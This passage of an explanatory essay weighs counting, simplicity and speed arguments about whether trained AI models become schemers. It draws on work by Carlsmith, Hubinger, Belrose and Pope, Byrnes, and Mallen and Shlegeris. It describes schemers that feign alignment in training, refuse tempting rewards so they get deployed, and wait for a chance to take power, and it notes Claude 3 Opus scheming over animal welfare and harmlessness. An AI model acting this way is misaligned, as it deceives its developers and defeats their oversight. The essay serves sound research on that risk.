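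To estimate this smaller saving, Carlsmith imagines that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, so a 50-bit label is enough to identify any one of them. If one parameter stores one bit, choosing a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters. The extra reasoning seems to use a larger share of the model's resources. If the model can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to decide to cooperate, it loses at least 0.1% of its thinking time. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, but he warns that these are toy calculations.

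The two fractions measure different resources, and nobody knows how much reward a model would lose by giving up that much of either. The calculation also assumes that simplicity helps because it frees parameters for other uses. If training instead halves a model's probability for every extra bit, as in Hubinger's account, the same 50 bits make the simpler goal 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely. So the saving could be negligible or decisive, depending on how the simplicity bias works. Experiments with small random networks support something like the exponential version, but they concern functions from inputs to outputs, not the goals of a model that already understands the world.

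If training had an exponential bias toward the simplest goal that leads to scheming, a model trained to collect gold coins might also end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, just because hydrogen was the easiest thing for it to aim at. Carlsmith doubts this and expects a schemer's goal to have some connection to its training. But if concepts that are prominent in training are easier to adopt as goals, the developers' intended goal should be easier to adopt too, since it is among the most prominent.

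### The parallel argument about memorizing

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't generalize. A network that has learned the right rule must give the right answers to new inputs, while one that has only memorized its training data can give any answers. There are more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by this argument we should expect networks to memorize, other things being equal.

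Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 possibilities for each number, which makes 100 million problems, and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every problem is therefore

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 assignments get all of those problems right, and by a rough calculation, only one in 10^185,000,000 of these also gets more than half of the other problems right. If we treated these assignments as equally likely, we would never expect a network to learn addition, yet the network did generalize to new problems. Researchers can poison networks so that they generalize badly, so an inability to do so doesn't explain this result.

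Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair. But a falling die can take any orientation, and if we gave every orientation the same probability, we would expect the die to land balanced on a corner or an edge far more often than it does. We could also divide the possibilities into "the AI schemes" and "it doesn't," and get a probability of 50% without knowing anything about AI. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument depends on the same rule, because people could have argued in the same way that memorization deserved serious weight, since a network can memorize in many ways.

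They treat the simplicity argument the same way. A network that memorizes the answers to its 992 training problems and answers zero to every other problem is more complex than one that can add, because storing 992 separate answers takes more space than a rule for addition. We might expect training to prefer the memorizing network if we considered only its very simple rule for problems outside the training data. A schemer with a simple goal would have no such list to store, so the comparison with memorizing is weaker here.

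Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. As evidence against scheming, they mention that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior suddenly when it detects a subtle sign that it can escape.

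Neither point is strong enough to support a figure that low. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text, so the depth of the network limits them less. The language model that learned to answer in German only when talking to Michael shows that a small cue can produce a large change in behavior. And refuting an argument for scheming leaves us more uncertain but doesn't by itself show that scheming is rare.

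### Counting parameter settings

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted parameter settings. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of parameters, and a rule for addition uses 100 of them. The other 900 can have any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. If memorizing the training problems takes 600 bits, only 400 remain, so at most 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorize them. The adding networks therefore outnumber the memorizing ones by at least 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, even though they all compute the same function and the memorizing networks may compute a vast number of different ones.

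If we count parameter settings, networks should generalize, as they do, which answers the parallel argument. The counting argument also becomes a claim about how much of parameter space schemers fill, a kind of claim that researchers can partly test by measuring volume. Hubinger said that we don't understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to do the count. A critic pointed out that Hubinger's talk had counted exactly one model like Jesus, which can't be a count of parameter settings. Hubinger answered that the talk gave only a high-level explanation.

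In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two forms of one argument. "The goal is" takes fewer words than "the goal is helpfulness," and if nothing specifies the rest, the model's goal will be whatever happens to be in memory. We can check the equivalence with a model that stores its goal in 20 bits. Suppose one of the 2²⁰ settings is the intended goal, each of the others is a different long-term goal, and all of them lead to full reward. If the bits are set at random, a schemer is about a million times as likely as the intended model. Measured by simplicity, the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify and "any goal" takes none, which gives the same ratio.

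If scheming required another 25 bits of machinery for reasoning about training, and the intended model could do without it, only one setting in 2²⁵ would contain that machinery. The intended model would then be 32 times as likely as a schemer. Byrnes accepts that scheming is harder than honesty for weak models, but replies that any powerful AI will already be able to plan and deceive. In that case the intended model would need the 25 bits too, and schemers would again be favored by a million to one. Both calculations assume that the goal is still random when the model becomes able to scheme. Before then, a model that wanted paperclips would have earned less reward than one with the intended goal, so training could already have set most of the 20 bits.

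### Whether counting adds anything

Zack Davis, who reviewed the essay, thinks its main point is important but doubts several of its other claims. Davis asks what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that we can both count and weight goals, and that under any reasonable weighting most goals will differ from what people want. Davis replied that the same reasoning would seem to rule out things that deep learning already does well. For example, assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages.

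Davis's other example is CoinRun, whose agents learned to seek the coin rather than follow some stranger rule once researchers had moved the coin in a few percent of the levels. Byrnes replies that this success has limited relevance, because CoinRun agents lost reward when they pursued something else. For a model that can scheme, every long-term goal leads to the right behavior in training, so training never penalizes the wrong goals.

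Byrnes's distinction explains why good generalization so far doesn't rule out scheming. But many of the strange rules in CoinRun would also have reduced reward very little, so training seems to have some inductive bias toward natural rules even when it hardly penalizes the others. Counting possible goals can't show whether this bias extends to the goals of a model that can scheme.

A forum post from May 2026 makes a more general objection, using a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside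 the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until we know the method.

The four-cue cart's chance of going to the closet likewise depended on how we drew its weights. The post compares counting goals to reading areas off a map on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. A commenter objected that friendly goals would fill a tiny share of almost any space we chose. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences that produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting should make us uncertain about an AI's goals, but does not accept that it justifies confidence in disaster.

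### Whether there is a goal to predict

Counting goals makes most sense if a network stores its goal in a separate part, and the rest of the network works toward whatever goal is stored there. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are more fundamental than behavior. They connect it to the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to things that explain other things. If goals explain behavior, we could treat goals, but not behaviors, as equally likely, and the parallel with memorizing would fail.

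Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, in which a goal is only a convenient summary of behavior. They argue that a network is unlikely to store its goal separately, because a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its current goal doesn't require. Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in the ordinary sense. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might exploit the classifier's mistakes rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits, for example by telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate.

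Belrose and Pope's test case is a frog that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used to argue against the theory of natural selection. Where frogs live, small black dots are usually flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots snap at the same things and eat equally well, so selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one the frog was aiming at, and concluded that the theory was at fault. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, conclude instead that the frog's aim is no more precise than its behavior. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in the situations they were likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope say gradient descent likewise only has to produce AIs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

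This answer declines to call either flies or dots the frog's true goal, but that doesn't help us predict whether the frog will snap at black pellets thrown to it in a laboratory. Belrose and Pope accept that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. For a schemer, that situation is a chance to take power, and developers need to know what the system will do before it gets that chance.

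Goal realism has the opposite problem, because it may describe a part that the network doesn't have. The CoinRun network assigned high value to being at the end wall but kept moving right when it could pass through, so it is unclear which of these a goal slot would contain. The maze network did have an internal representation of its destination that researchers could edit, but the network tended to go to both the cheese and the corner. Researchers therefore have to check each network to see whether its goal can be separated from its planner. Hubinger and Carlsmith both describe the clean division into goal and planner as a simplification. A schemer might not need this division, since people scheme without any obvious goal slot.

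Reductionists can predict goals from behavior in the training data. If the data show someone pursuing a goal, a model that imitates that person well will act as if it had a similar goal. But Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Predicting that still requires an account of inductive bias.

### A prior over motivations

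*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) offers a forecast that doesn't depend on a goal slot. It uses "motivation" for a pattern of behavior in which the model tends to choose actions that it expects to lead to a certain result. A motivation gains influence to the extent that it leads to behavior that training reinforces.

One way to predict an AI's motivations is to sort them by their place in a chain of causes. Good actions lead to reward, reward gives the motivation behind them influence after deployment, and that influence leads to long-term results. A reward-seeker aims for the reward that gets it selected, while a schemer aims for something that follows from being selected. A model might also have a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader. In a simple version of this analysis, training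 favors all three equally. It favors the developers' intended motivation less whenever the reward is flawed, because a model that declines to cheat will sometimes earn less reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference. If we take the comparison literally, the odds between two motivations A and B after training are

P(A | training) / P(B | training) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [fitness of A / fitness of B]

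When the two are equally fit, the last factor is 1, so the forecast depends entirely on the prior. Several considerations bear on that prior, and they favor different motivations:

| Consideration | What it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Reward-seeking or scheming over a mixture of drives | One general motivation may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
| Counting | Scheming over reward-seeking | Many different long-term goals lead to scheming |
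| Speed | Reward-seeking over scheming, and a mixture of drives over both | Narrow habits require less reasoning |
| Disuse | Reward-seeking over scheming | A schemer in training only ever pursues reward, so its other tendencies may waste away |
| Pretraining | Motivations close to those of the pretrained model | Training can't reinforce behavior that the model never tries |

Suppose counting makes scheming 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, while speed and disuse each make it 50 times less likely. The odds of scheming to reward-seeking are then 0.4 to 1. If counting contributes a factor of 10,000 instead, the odds are 4 to 1. Nobody has measured any of these factors, and we can't simply multiply them if they overlap, as counting and simplicity do in Byrnes's account.

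Some of these biases may not belong in the prior. One commenter argued that slow reasoning should matter only if it lowers the reward, in which case it affects fitness rather than the prior. Mallen replied that a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, and that gradient descent might also favor shorter computations for reasons unrelated to reward.

The one actual schemer that Mallen and Shlegeris discuss fits the counting argument poorly. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rarely schemed, but it did so for the sake of animal welfare in some contexts and harmlessness in others. A random choice among all possible long-term goals would be very unlikely to produce these two. Both are familiar human concerns, and Anthropic trained the model to value harmlessness, so the case suggests that pretraining and the content of later training influence a schemer's goals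 more than the number of possible goals does.

The forecast also depends on how developers test their models. Developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker will accept, but a schemer may refuse so that the developers will still deploy it. If developers discard the models that accept and train again, they could end up selecting for schemers. But a schemer that often mistakes traps for real opportunities will reveal itself.

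Mallen and Shlegeris say their model would be of little use if each stage of training depended heavily on the one before. For instance, if training punished an AI for an early attempt at cheating, the AI might never try a subtler method that would have worked. Their model also leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own goals. When a reader asked about newer research on the priors, Mallen knew of almost none. He had, however, written a proposal for experiments on simplicity, speed and how prominent a goal is in training.
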